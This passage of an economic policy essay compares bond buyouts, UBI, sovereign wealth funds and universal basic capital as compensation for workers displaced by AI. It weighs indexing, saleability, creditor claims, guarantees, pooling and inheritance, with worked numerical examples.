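The table compares the usual form of each scheme. Lawmakers could change many of the answers.

| | Wage bought out in bonds | UBI | Sovereign wealth fund | UBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep up with prices or incomes? | No, unless indexed | Only if the law raises it | If the fund's assets do | If the person's shares do |
| Can the holder sell or borrow against it? | Yes | Usually not | No | Yes, unless restricted |
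| Who has to pay? | The government | The government | Companies, then the government | Companies |
| Can creditors claim the capital? | Yes | There is none to claim | No | Yes, unless protected |
| Is the risk pooled? | No | Across taxpayers | Across companies and citizens | Across companies, if held in a broad fund |
| Do children inherit it? | Yes | They get their own | They get their own | Yes |

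### Prices, incomes or profits?

Indexing payments to prices protects what they can buy, as Taiwan's crop bonds did for its landlords. Indexing them to average income would also protect the holder's relative position, and in the example would make them worth far more. But indexing shifts the risk to the guarantor. In a crisis, a government might break a promise to match rising prices when it could have kept a smaller one. A promise indexed to income would be easier to keep, as long as tax revenue grew with income.

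Shares in AI companies are rough insurance for workers, because the shares may rise in value if AI displaces them. But today's leading companies could lose to competitors, and a worker who held their shares could lose her savings as well as her job. A broad fund that also owns the businesses using AI is safer, though it gains less if profits go mainly to a few AI companies.

### Freedom to sell and to pay debts

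A limit on selling protects people from hasty decisions and keeps ownership spread out. It must also cover future income. The seventh duke of Leinster sold his future income even though a trust protected his family's capital. Trammell and Ho note that a government could restrict borrowing against UBI, as American law already does with social security.

People sometimes have good reasons to sell, such as illness or a course that leads to a better job, and Anthropic would allow withdrawals for retraining and relocation. A ban on selling would also make claims easier for the state to cancel, because banks and savers would never own them. A reasonable compromise would be to limit the share of a claim that people can sell each year, which would stop millions of displaced workers from selling everything at once in a crash.

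A similar choice is whether to let creditors seize the compensation. If they could, a worker with $840,000 in bonds and $300,000 in debts would keep $540,000, which would pay $37,800 a year. She would be free of the debt, but the buyout would no longer replace her wage. Russian nobles and Caribbean planters lost much of their compensation to creditors.

The opposite rule, barring creditors from the asset entirely, would make it harder for people to borrow when they needed to. It could also hurt a debtor if it stopped her from repaying voluntarily. A credit card debt of $20,000 at 20% interest costs $4,000 a year, while $20,000 of 7% bonds earns $1,400, so she would be better off selling the bonds and paying off the card. The law could protect the asset from seizure and still let her sell it to repay her debts.

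### Who guarantees the payment?

A UBI depends on the government continuing to pay it. India's princes had a constitutional guarantee of their payments, and Parliament removed it. A sovereign wealth fund has assets behind it, but citizens still rely on politicians to share out the returns. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would have to approve each year's spending. The bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model, but by the bill's own figures, Alaska's yearly dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

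Citizens may also struggle to check what the fund owns. The American government has already put $27 billion into company stakes, many of which Fortune (2026) found hard to trace. The government has filed nothing with the securities regulator about its stakes in private companies.

With UBC, the companies pay the shareholders directly, so a government that wanted the money would have to tax the dividends or take the shares. But if the shares collapse, nobody has to make up the loss. State ownership gives the government more power over companies, though it may not use that power to protect workers. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that such a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

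### Pooling

Pooling investments protects people from choosing the wrong company or selling at the wrong moment. Workers with no experience of investing might otherwise risk too much on one company, as the Leinster trustees did on one borrower. A sovereign wealth fund spreads the risk across the whole population, including people who were never employed.

The drawback is that everyone in the pool depends on the same managers. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, Blasi, who studies employee ownership, says he wants public AI funds to be able to borrow and issue bonds. A fund that borrowed $50 for every $100 of its own would gain more in good years. If its investments halved in value, it would have $75 left and still owe $50, so its owners would have lost 75% of their money. With separate accounts, one bad decision would not affect everyone, and a future government would have to take millions of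 people's property to get all the money.

Even a very large fund might not replace wages. Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to Prospect. Paying out 3% a year would give each person about $11,700, less than a fifth of a $60,000 wage.

### What do children receive?

Letting heirs inherit the payments costs the state less than one might expect. At 7% interest, paying someone $58,800 a year for 40 years costs about $784,000 today, only 7% less than the $840,000 needed to pay it forever. For an older worker with 20 years to live, payments that ended at death would cost about $623,000, or 26% less than paying forever.

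If the worker leaves the $840,000 to three children, each gets $280,000 in bonds, which pay $19,600 a year, and inflation will already have reduced what that buys. An only child gets the full amount, while children whose parents never had a job to sell get nothing. UBI or a dividend from a sovereign wealth fund avoids these inequalities by giving every child the same claim, but parents then have no capital of their own to pass on. A family that distrusts the state might reasonably prefer to own bonds or shares.

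A government could instead give each newborn a new block of shares. It would have to buy the shares, collect them from companies as a tax, or reclaim them when their holders died. Without new grants, the first generation's families would keep the original shares, and children born later would depend on what their parents had saved.
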